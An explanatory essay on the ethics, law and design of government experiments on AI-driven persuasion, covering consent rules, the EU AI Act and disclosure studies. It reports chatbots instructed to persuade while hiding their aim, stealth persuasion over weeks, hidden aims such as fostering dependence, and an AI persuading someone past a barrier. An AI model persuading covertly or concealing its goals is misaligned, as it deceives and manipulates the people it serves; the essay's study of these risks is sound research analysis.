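# Ethical and Valid Designs for Public-Sector Experiments on AI-Driven Influence

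## What an influence experiment is and why public bodies run them

An influence experiment is a study in which researchers try to change what people believe or do and measure how far they succeed. They randomly assign some people to receive the influence attempt, such as a leaflet, an advertisement or a conversation with a chatbot, and the rest to a comparison group that doesn't. Political scientists, psychologists and marketers ran such studies long before chatbots could produce arguments. Governments now run them on AI because a fluent chatbot can argue a case to a very large number of people at once, and nobody can tell from its text alone how many of them it will influence.

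### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose a town wants to know whether a chatbot can persuade residents to support a charge on driving into the centre. Researchers recruit 200 residents and ask them to rate the statement "The town should charge drivers to enter the centre" on an attitude scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). A computer picks 100 residents at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the other 100 talk with the same chatbot about gardening. Then everyone rates the statement again. The average rises from 50 to 58 among the residents who heard the case for the charge, and from 50 to 52 in the gardening group. The effect is the six-point gap between 58 and 52.

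The gardening group moved by two points even though nobody argued with its members. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question, or because of that day's news. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with eight points. Random assignment also makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If residents had picked their own topic, those who chose to discuss the charge might have been readier to accept it from the start.

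Readers cannot directly compare six points on this scale with half a point on a five-point scale, so researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the residents' ratings have an SD of 24 points, the effect is 6/24, or 0.25 SD. The measured effect also depends partly on chance. With 100 people in each group, a simple comparison of the final ratings gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about −1 to 13 points, which includes zero. With 1,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about 4 to 8 points, which is why studies of AI persuasion often recruit thousands of people.

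The comparison group's task also determines what the experiment measures. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who had none, so its figures include all of the conversation's effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), gave its comparison group one-sided information cards to read. This made it a stricter test, since it measured only what talking to the model added to one-sided reading.

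### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation is the harmful part of it. Rational persuasion does not hide its goal and relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, which the listener is free to weigh and reject. The town's chatbot persuades rationally if it cites pollution readings from the high street. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, as the chatbot would if it invented a deadline to rush people into agreeing. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion, which takes options away, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, are separate categories.

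Manipulation, defined this way, can do two kinds of harm. It always does what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide, even when the person is not persuaded. It does outcome harm only when it works and the change goes against the person's interests. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act leans towards outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator cannot infer one kind of harm from the other. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it changed people's minds.

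An attitude scale cannot separate the two either, because a six-point shift looks the same whether pollution readings or a fake deadline produced it. Many experiments also fall between the definitions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used an instruction common in this research, telling the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence while hiding that it means to persuade. This only partly fits the definition of rational persuasion, because the chatbot uses facts but conceals its goal.

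### Kinds of study

Some studies have no human audience. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of up to 100,000 software agents and compared runs with and without a group of accounts pushing a campaign. Such a simulation shows how a campaign might unfold under stated assumptions, but the paper states explicitly that its measure does not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation puts no participants at risk, though someone could use a campaign plan that does well in it to influence real people.

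Experiments with human participants capture what simulations leave out. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), written on behalf of a team at the AI Security Institute, argues that how persuasive a message is depends on who hears it, what that person already thought and how long the exposure lasts. Most of the evidence on people comes from survey experiments, which pay participants to read or discuss material chosen by the researchers within a questionnaire. These experiments show what a persuasive message does once someone is paying attention to it, and they expose only people who agreed to take part, usually for minutes.

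A field experiment studies people as they go about their ordinary activities. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation in a survey. A field experiment with consenting participants can therefore show how much influence remains in everyday use. But those participants are exposed for longer and notice less, and they may not have agreed to every argument they encounter, even though they agreed to the study.

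A covert field experiment studies people without their knowledge, which shows how they respond when they suspect nothing. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on the discussion site Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) and *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) covered the outcry that followed. Such experiments expose people to risk without their consent, including bystanders who only read the thread.

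### What governments want to know

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the clearest example of a state body doing this work. The British government set it up in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. According to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, its work on "human influence" consists mainly of laboratory studies with human users, covering open persuasion and manipulation, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and steering too subtle for the user to notice. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) reported in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that the institute's largest persuasion study, run with Oxford and other universities, involved 76,977 UK adults and that the government's science and technology department paid for it. The institute wrote at the time that there was little evidence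 of anyone using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale, and it wanted to find the real risks before that changed.

Public bodies run these experiments partly to test the safety of models. Gausen describes influence over people as part of many other dangers, since an AI system that cannot get past a technical barrier might persuade someone to open it. AISI passes its findings to the companies that build the models as well as to ministers.

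Election oversight is another reason to run these experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. An authority deciding how strictly to police this needs to know how many votes such conversations shift.

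Regulators can also use experiments to find out whether a rule works. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a label on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July. The chatbot was about as persuasive with the label as without it, and 98–99% of participants in every group, including the one that saw no label, knew they had talked to a chatbot. If the rule is meant to make chatbots less persuasive, this is evidence that it will do little.

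Governments also have reason to test their own messages. A health ministry that wants more people vaccinated has an interest in whether a chatbot would do better than a leaflet, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect governments to find chatbots an attractive channel for informing people and building support. In such an experiment, the state is testing persuasion that it may later use on the public, rather than studying someone else's influence.

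### The state as experimenter

Ontario could have imposed its basic income scheme on everyone by law, so MacKay and Chakrabarti ask, in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, why the province should need consent to try it on a few people. They argue that it does not, provided that the institution behind the experiment has a right to rule over that area of policy and that collecting the data does not infringe anyone's right to run their own life. For actual regulations, they add the safeguard that asking for consent must be impracticable. Tennessee's experiment with class sizes in 79 schools passes their test, although most of the parents and teachers never gave consent. Universities and companies cannot use this justification because they have no right to rule over the public.

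How far this argument applies to influence experiments is doubtful. MacKay and Chakrabarti's cases concern schools, food benefits and malaria control, not opinions. They suggest as a rule of thumb that an institution without the authority to enact a policy in some area probably lacks the authority to experiment on people there. A legislature in a liberal democracy may not require its residents to favour nuclear disarmament, so by this rule it has no authority to test in secret whether a chatbot can make them favour it. A trial of two wordings for a tax reminder is much closer to the class-size example, because sending tax reminders is already the government's business.

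The state also owes its citizens political neutrality. The Government Communication Service's *Propriety and ethics* states that British officials must uphold integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and that ministers must keep public resources out of party political work. During elections, official activity must not appear to compete with the campaign for public attention, and the Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) extends this convention to public bodies. The UK Government's *May 2025 elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* (2025) goes further and rules out any activity that could call officials' impartiality into question.

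An experiment can strain these duties without any partisan intent. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to talk consenting UK adults into signing real petitions without revealing that aim. Four of the five authors have posts at AISI, and the institute's own Research Assurance Board approved the work. The petitions included calls to match seats in parliament to votes, to let asylum seekers work and to oppose facial recognition. The conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two studies, and every signature counted for one side of a public argument. The petitions came from charities and campaign groups, so a ban on party political use does not clearly cover them. But an opponent of voting reform could fairly ask why a government institute was helping to gather signatures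 for it. The institute's earlier study with Oxford mostly avoided this problem because it used a politically balanced set of 707 issues and measured only opinions.

Finally, a government can use what it learns from an influence experiment to influence the people it studied. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that highly persuasive AI could concentrate influence in the hands of actors who are already powerful, including nation states. AISI shares its findings across the British government but, according to its research agenda, cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. That may be sensible security practice, but it means citizens have to take partly on trust that research into resisting persuasion will not improve the state's own ability to persuade.

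### Realism against respect

Respect for participants calls for telling them what the researchers are doing and why, but a realistic experiment often has to tell them less, because people outside a study seldom get such a warning. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when participants saw no notice, and by 6.3 points when a card disclosed its persuasive purpose and quoted its instructions. A government that disclosed this much while trying to learn what a disguised campaign could do to voters would have measured only half the effect.

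Asking for consent can also distort a result. When the US Department of Agriculture tested whether a rebate of 30 cents on the dollar would lead people on food benefits to buy more fruit and vegetables, it enrolled 7,500 recipients without asking for their consent. MacKay and Chakrabarti defend this choice, arguing that people who volunteer for such a scheme may differ from people who do not, and that a real change to the benefit would have arrived by letter, with no request for permission.

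The conflict between disclosure and realism is sharper for some facts than for others. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labeling the chatbot as AI left its persuasive effect practically unchanged, so researchers running a similar study could disclose this with almost no loss of realism. Disclosing the purpose did reduce realism, and the purpose is the fact that participants have most reason to want to know.

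## Who approves the experiment and under which rules

Suppose a US federal department runs a rent-assistance programme and has a chatbot on its website. It wants to know whether the chatbot can persuade recipients to join a voluntary job-training scheme that the department already offers. A computer would assign 2,000 users to a chatbot that argues for the scheme whenever the conversation allows, and another 2,000 to one that only answers their questions. Nobody would tell the users about the study. One official suggests a second version, in which the chatbot would try to change users' views on a contested policy by arguing for a work requirement that the department hopes to introduce.

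### The Belmont principles

American research rules rest on the Belmont Report, which a national commission completed in 1979. The abuses it describes include the Tuskegee study, whose researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated to follow the course of the disease. The full text, in *Read the Belmont Report* from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the most benefit for the least risk. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

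Both versions of the chatbot study strain the first principle, because users would have no say in taking part. The commission accepted that researchers sometimes have to withhold information, but only if the study cannot work otherwise, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate and for sharing the results. Inconvenience to the researcher is not a good enough reason. Researchers must also answer direct questions about the research truthfully. A user may well ask the chatbot whether the conversation is part of an experiment, so its instructions must not make it deny this.

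Choosing rent-assistance recipients as subjects also raises a problem of justice. The commission warned against choosing groups such as welfare patients for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". Rent-assistance recipients are easy to reach because they depend on the department, and some may suspect that they will lose their benefit if they ignore the chatbot's advice.

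The commission was thinking mainly of medicine. In a footnote, it declined to set any policy on social experimentation and left that to a successor body. The federal regulation on human research nevertheless covers social experiments.

### Does the study count as research?

The Common Rule is part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), 15 other departments and agencies had adopted the Department of Health and Human Services' basic policy by 1991, and it hardly changed until a major revision in 2017. The rule applies to research on people that a participating department conducts, funds or regulates. The current text, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, defines research as a systematic investigation that aims "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

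The chatbot study is systematic, since it uses random assignment and a comparison group. But the department could argue that it only wants to improve its own website and that the results will not show anything about chatbots elsewhere. If that argument succeeds, the Common Rule does not apply and no ethics board has to see the plan. In *Reflections on the ethics of social experimentation*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys (2015) points out that such distinctions are shaky, because they assume that someone can gather systematic evidence of a reliable effect without learning anything general. The Belmont Report is stricter and calls for review of any activity with an element of research in it. Under the Common Rule, however, the head of the department that wants to run the experiment has the final say on whether the rule applies, though that judgement must be consistent with the Belmont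 principles.

Security agencies can also avoid the rule by classifying work as operational. The rule's definition of research excludes "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. The rule can still bind security agencies, and it lists the Defense Department and the CIA as examples. An agency would struggle to describe a questionnaire study of foreign propaganda as an operation. But if it compared two sets of AI-written messages during a campaign it was already running, it could classify the comparison as part of the campaign without needing anyone outside the agency to agree.

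### Two exemptions

Research can still avoid full review if it falls into an exempt category. One such category, "benign behavioral interventions", suits survey experiments. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand to the intervention and to data collection. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to do significant lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The study also needs at least one of three privacy protections: records that do not readily identify anyone, answers that would do no damage if they leaked, or a limited review by an ethics board. Deception rules out the exemption unless participants agree in advance to be unaware of or misled about the study's nature or purpose, an arrangement called authorised deception.

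An advisory committee's guidance, published by HHS (2017), interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion like that of Velez and colleagues would be far too long. The committee also gives examples of what counts as benign. The exemption covers a test of tipping policies on restaurant customers who know that the study will withhold some facts until the end. But it excludes a study in which a simulated dating app rejects every student, even if the students have agreed to have information withheld, because the study is designed to make them feel rejected. In the committee's view, people may count as having agreed simply by voluntarily completing a computer task that they know will collect research data.

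Neither version of the rent-assistance study qualifies, because the users would not know they were in a study. Either version would probably qualify if the department moved it into a paid survey, with a ten-minute conversation and a notice that some details would come later. The condition on lasting harm is the hardest to apply. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after they had discussed a policy with an AI persuader, 1.9 points of an initial 12.9-point effect remained. The exemption provides no test for whether a small, lasting change in someone's politics is "adverse".

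The exemption for studies of public benefit and service programmes is much wider. It lets a federal department study such a programme, the procedures for obtaining its benefits, or possible changes to the programme. The department does not need consent, a minimal-risk test or an ethics board. The exemption sets no condition on deception and can extend to children. The department only has to put the project on a public list before the study begins.

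The training version fits this exemption easily. The department could secretly test persuasion on people who depend on it for their rent, and the exemption's only specific safeguard would be an entry on a website. The work-requirement version fits less well, because it studies opinions about a programme rather than the programme itself. But the exemption also covers "possible changes in or alternatives to" programmes, and a department could argue that measuring public acceptance of a change is part of examining that change. That would stretch the wording, but no outside board would have to approve the interpretation.

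MacKay and Chakrabarti's argument about the authority to govern gives some support to this exemption, but not to its use for the work-requirement version, because a department's authority to impose a work requirement does not include the authority to make people approve of it.

### When an ethics board can waive consent

A separate rule covers programmes under state or local officials. An ethics board reviews the plan, but it may waive consent if the project examines a public benefit or service programme and could not practicably go ahead without the waiver. The board does not have to find that the risk is minimal.

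For other research, a board can waive consent only on stricter terms:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably do so in any other form;
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

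If the work-requirement version did not get an exemption, it would have to meet these terms. The department could probably show minimal risk, because the standard is the risk of daily life, and most people come across political arguments all the time. It could also argue that asking for consent would alert users and spoil the result. A sceptical board member would have a stronger case on rights and welfare. People visit a benefits website because they need help with their rent, and they cannot easily go elsewhere if it starts showing them political arguments.

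A US ethics board has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no ties to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The institution's officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. The head of a federal department may waive parts of the Common Rule for a study or a whole class of studies. The department must normally publish a notice that justifies the waiver under the Belmont principles.

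These rules may soon change. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that the government had dismissed Molly Klote, the director of HHS's Office for Human Research Protections, after six months in the post. She had just arranged funding for someone to study parts of the revised rule. Gill (2026), a critic of the administration, wrote that September in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* that HHS had given notice of a deregulatory rule that would redefine "undue influence" over vulnerable participants. That definition could matter a great deal for a study of benefit recipients.

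### British practice

Britain has no general statute for social research like the Common Rule. Universities run their own ethics committees. The Government Social Research profession, which includes many of the civil service's research staff, publishes guidance that calls for obtaining informed consent and avoiding harm. Departments arrange their own checks.

Several bodies approve the studies that AISI runs with universities. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its experiments with 76,977 people had approval from a departmental committee at Oxford, a Research Assurance board at AISI and a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The later contests between AI and expert human persuaders had approval from Oxford and from AISI's board. Participants in both projects gave informed consent, although in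 the later one the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

Both papers give reference numbers for the university approvals but none for AISI's own. Their approval statements also omit who sits on AISI's board, what standards it applies and whether it includes anyone from outside the institute. These details matter because the board belongs to the organisation whose work it reviews. University committees add a second opinion, but they are not wholly separate from the institute, since three of the later paper's authors have posts at both Oxford and AISI. This does not show that any committee was lenient, but outsiders have little information with which to judge the reviews, and a study by AISI staff alone might have no reviewer but the institute's board. A university committee may also lack the power to stop a study. In the Reddit experiment, the Zurich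 committee could only advise.

AISI has one safeguard that the Common Rule does not require. Under its policy, Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations from the later project and withheld the rest, partly because the conversations often contain personal data and partly because someone could train a more persuasive model on transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect. In the institute's earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues showed that this was possible by using 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would persuade best. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a far larger commercial model.

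### European law

An agency in the European Union would also have to comply with the AI Act, in addition to any ethical review that other laws require. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Honest arguments for job training fall outside the ban, but it might cover a chatbot that invented a deadline and frightened tenants into giving up a benefit.

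Article 50's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI does not apply where this is obvious. A study like AISI's, in which participants could not be sure what they were talking to, would need to rely on the Act's exclusions for research.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two research exclusions. One covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A survey experiment with a purpose-built chatbot would probably fall outside the Act. A department that put the same chatbot on its public website, to serve users as well as to study them, would have a much weaker claim to either exclusion.

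The rules are stricter for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Under Articles 60 and 61, a provider testing such a system in the real world must submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain its approval, which is normally assumed if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent after learning about the test's nature and objectives, and they may withdraw at any time and have their personal data deleted. An experiment that secretly used a chatbot to change votes could not meet these terms.

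Still, a state could run much political persuasion outside the high-risk category. The definition refers to votes rather than opinions, so a chatbot that argued for a work requirement and never mentioned an election might not fall within it. The Act also defines real-world testing partly by its aim of checking compliance with the Act, whereas an influence experiment measures how much people change their minds. If a trial did not count as testing, the agency could not use the testing rules, and releasing the chatbot to the public could instead trigger the ordinary duties for a system in service. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves a gap much like the American one.

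The start dates differ too. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the general start date, including for the testing rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest. An agency therefore has to confirm which duties are already binding before it plans a trial around them.

Data protection law may constrain a political study more than the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation treats information that reveals political opinions as a special category, and Article 9 forbids processing it unless an exception applies. A conversation about a work requirement will often reveal such opinions even if the chatbot never asks for them. Explicit consent is one exception, but the regulation's preamble warns that consent may not be freely given where a public authority has much more power than the person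 it asks. Another exception covers scientific research, if EU or national law provides a basis for the processing and suitable safeguards. Britain has kept this structure and also requires that processing for research not be likely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress.

Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisers to label their messages and name the sponsor. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it does not cover chatbots. An agency that tested both a political advertisement and a political chatbot might have to name a sponsor only for the advertisement.

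### Who is responsible for the treatment?

Government experiments often involve two organisations. For example, a university team might plan the training version and analyse the data, while the department's own chatbot persuades people. Humphreys discusses this arrangement in *Ethical Challenges of Embedded Experimentation*, using a harder case. A police force that disperses protesters with water cannon asks a researcher to vary their use at random to learn what effect the cannon have. No protester has agreed to this, and no researcher could legally do it alone. But the police will use the cannon anyway, and the researcher could design the study so that the police use them less at some protests.

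One answer is what Humphreys calls the "spheres of ethics" argument. The agency takes responsibility for the treatment under the standards that apply to governments, and the researchers take responsibility for the research under their own. The main reason for this division is that the treatment would go ahead without the researchers, and it is better to know its effects. The agency may also understand the programme better and be easier to hold to account. Not every government action needs the consent of those it affects; for example, police do not need the consent of potential burglars to decide where to patrol. If researchers could study only what their own rules would permit, many public programmes would go unevaluated, and the people affected would be no better off.

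Humphreys sees two weaknesses in this argument. First, the agency may not be independent of the researchers. A researcher could advise on a programme as a consultant and then return for the data as an academic, using the agency mainly as a cover. Second, the agency's ethical standards may be bad. Doctors who experimented on people for the Nazi government could have said that they were leaving the ethics to their partner. Humphreys suggests that the professions could formally recognise certain kinds of partner as legitimate, but they would still have to decide which governments qualify.

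Even an independent agency may change its programme to suit a study. Humphreys imagines a charity that plans to give $100 each to 1,000 poor families. To produce a clearer result, the researchers persuade it to give $200 each to 500 of them, picked at random. Taking part puts no family at risk, and an ethics board might find nothing wrong, but the other 500 families go without money they would have received.

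For the training version, a university could reasonably leave responsibility to the department if the department had already decided that its chatbot should promote the scheme and the researchers only determined which users it approached first. The university could not do so if the researchers wrote the persuasive instructions, or if the department turned on the persuasion so that the researchers could study it. Humphreys considers an intervention that exists to support the research to be the researchers' own experiment, subject to the usual consent requirements. Experiments in Governance and Politics, a network of political scientists that includes Humphreys, recommends a written agreement on who has primary responsibility for the intervention and asks researchers to disclose their part in designing it.

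The argument does not apply when a body like AISI designs, delivers and analyses an experiment itself, because there is no second party to take responsibility. It also does not justify the work-requirement version, because the department would be using a public service to build support for its own proposal, and its right to do that is the point in dispute.

### What ethics review leaves out

Ethics review protects participants, but an influence experiment may harm people who are not participants. If the training scheme has few places, recipients whom the chatbot persuades may take them from others who needed them more. If the experiment becomes public, people outside the study may stop trusting the benefits chatbot with questions about their rent. The work-requirement version could also affect an election in which the policy is an issue. Each participant might change only slightly, but the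 election result would bind everyone in the district. Humphreys cites research on the behaviour of pivotal voters as a case where those most likely to be harmed are not the subjects, and later guidance from the American Political Science Association directly addresses effects on political processes.

The Belmont Report recognised that research can put society at large at risk, although it gave special weight to participants. Under the narrower Common Rule, a board weighs "risks to subjects" against benefits to them and the value of the knowledge gained, but it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy. This limit is sensible because without it a board could block a sound study out of fear that the findings would help a policy its members disliked. But it depends on the assumption that the main product of research is knowledge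 that others will debate before anyone acts on it. An influence experiment can also produce a working method of persuasion, which the agency that ran it could start using the next day.

The limit allows a board to consider harm that the experiment itself does to outsiders while it is running, but the approval criteria do not require this. The reporting rules do cover outsiders, since institutions must promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", but a vote may already have taken place by then. An agency that wants these risks examined beforehand can ask the board to invite outside experts, who may help with the review but may not vote on approval. For the work-requirement version, these experts could include an election official and someone who represents tenants.

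## What participants are told and how it changes the result

Even when an ethics board requires consent, someone must still decide what to tell participants before they agree. Suppose an election regulator wants to know how far a campaign's chatbot can move opinion on a rail fare freeze. It could show every participant the chatbot's instructions, or tell them only that they will have a conversation and answer some questions. People can consent to either study, but the results may be very different.

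### From full disclosure to none

With full disclosure, participants learn the purpose and method of the study before they start. The regulator would tell them that the chatbot will argue for the fare freeze, how it will do so and what the researchers will measure. Participants can then refuse for any reason. But those who agree will be on their guard, unlike the targets of a disguised campaign.

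A general warning describes the kind of material that may appear without revealing what each person will get. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. In some groups the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. The consent form listed "mild persuasive language or emotionally charged topics similar to everyday online messages" among the risks. Velez and colleagues told participants before their eight-week study that they might be exposed to persuasive information. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) warned participants that the information they saw might not be accurate.

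Researchers can also ask people to accept incomplete disclosure. Shen and colleagues wrote in the same form that "we will not describe all study details up front" and promised to explain more at the end. People who agree to this know they are missing something but have no particular reason to think anything in the form is false.

Authorised deception, as Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) proposed it in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, goes further by telling people plainly that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". Their model form adds that valid results depend on the deception, that an independent ethics committee has checked the description of the main risks and benefits, and that the investigator will explain everything at the end. They object to softer wording, such as that used in one drug experiment, where researchers warned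 volunteers that some information "may be inaccurate" although the design involved lying to two of the four groups.

Jones, Wong and colleagues used authorised deception to study AI advice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They told students in the consent form that some deception was necessary and that a full debriefing would follow. The students then discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot. In one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations.

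Researchers do not always distinguish authorised deception from incomplete disclosure. Shen and colleagues describe their own study as authorised deception, although their form told participants only that details would be left out. That wording may satisfy the American exemption for benign interventions, but it falls short of what Miller and colleagues recommend.

If the regulator wanted to study a discussion forum, it could ask the moderators for permission instead of each member. Moderators know the forum's rules and can refuse an experiment that would damage the forum. They could also announce the study and let members opt out. However, moderators have authority over what members post, not over whether they take part in research, and members who missed the announcement wouldn't know about the study. The moderators' permission is therefore a useful extra safeguard, but the regulator would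 still need each member's consent.

Finally, researchers can run the study without asking participants for consent. In the United States this usually requires an exemption or a waiver, and participants may learn about the study only from a debriefing, if they get one.

### An experiment on disclosure itself

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how much some of these choices matter. Their 1,500 British participants each rated one of 60 policies on three sliders, which the researchers averaged into a score from 0 to 100. Each participant then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated the policy again. The researchers introduced the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", but instructed the chatbot to hide its persuasive goal.

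A computer assigned each participant to one of three groups. The server that ran the chatbot never received the assignment, so the chatbot could not adapt its arguments to what people had read.

| Group | What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494 people) | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both identifying the partner as an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
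| AI label and intent (497 people) | The same card with the chatbot's aim and instructions added, and a banner repeating the aim | 6.3 points |

The third group's card read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." It named the policy, quoted the chatbot's instructions and warned that the chatbot would not admit what it was doing. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds.

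The AI label seemed to make no difference, but a study with too few participants can miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat an effect of less than 3.7 points in either direction as too small to matter. They based this limit on a pilot, in which 3.7 points was about 0.15 standard deviations.

In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the label changes persuasion by at least 3.7 points and look for evidence that the effect is smaller, testing increases and decreases separately. In an ordinary test, they would assume that it has no effect and look for evidence against that. The label passes the equivalence test if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7. After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, the researchers estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with an interval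 from −1.97 to 2.08, so it passed. Any effect was therefore probably smaller than the limit the researchers had chosen, but the label could still have lowered persuasion by a point or so.

The likely reason is that the label told people little they did not know, since nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without it. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their finding may not extend to social media feeds, where people often cannot tell who or what wrote a post. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for written messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed AI-written policy messages to 1,601 Americans, telling some that the writer was an AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest nothing about the writer. The messages moved views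 by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference.

Disclosing the intent as well lowered the shift by about 6.8 points compared with either of the other groups. Of these participants, 15.5% wrote at least one explicit phrase of disagreement, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. Those told the intent also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

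Only 79.1% of the third group correctly recalled the intent disclosure. The researchers used this to estimate a complier effect, the effect on people whom the disclosure reached. In this analysis, assignment to the intent disclosure lowered the shift by 6.66 points compared with the label alone. Dividing by 0.777, the difference in recall between the two groups, gives 8.57 points. The calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who failed to recall it. That may be wrong, since someone can read the disclosure, resist the chatbot because of it and later forget it.

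Rauchfleisch and Jungherr list several limits. Their third card combined the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to conceal the aim, so they cannot tell which of these mattered. They tested one model with one strong set of instructions, and chose issues on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade. The effect of disclosure may fade as people get used to it. It could also be larger in a real campaign, where some people would read the notice and leave, while participants had to stay for at least two rounds.

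The study also had no group that talked to a chatbot about something else, so part of the 12.6-point change might have happened without persuasion. This affects the claim that disclosure halves persuasion, though not the gaps between groups. If two points of the change would have happened anyway, persuasion would account for 10.6 points without disclosure and 4.3 with it, a cut of about 60%.

### Milder warnings

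A vaguer warning from the regulator might respect participants but could still affect the result. In two studies with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a language model tried to change people's political views. Before the conversation, some participants read that such models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and can be "'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". This text reduced attitude change by about 46% (95% confidence interval 33% to 58%), even though it did not mention what the model in the study would do.

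In the second study, Orchinik and Rand also told some people which way the model would argue, and this made no significant difference. They did not run an equivalence test on that comparison, so they may have missed a modest effect of the extra detail. Even so, a consent form with a similar general warning, read just before the chat, could change the result almost as much as full disclosure.

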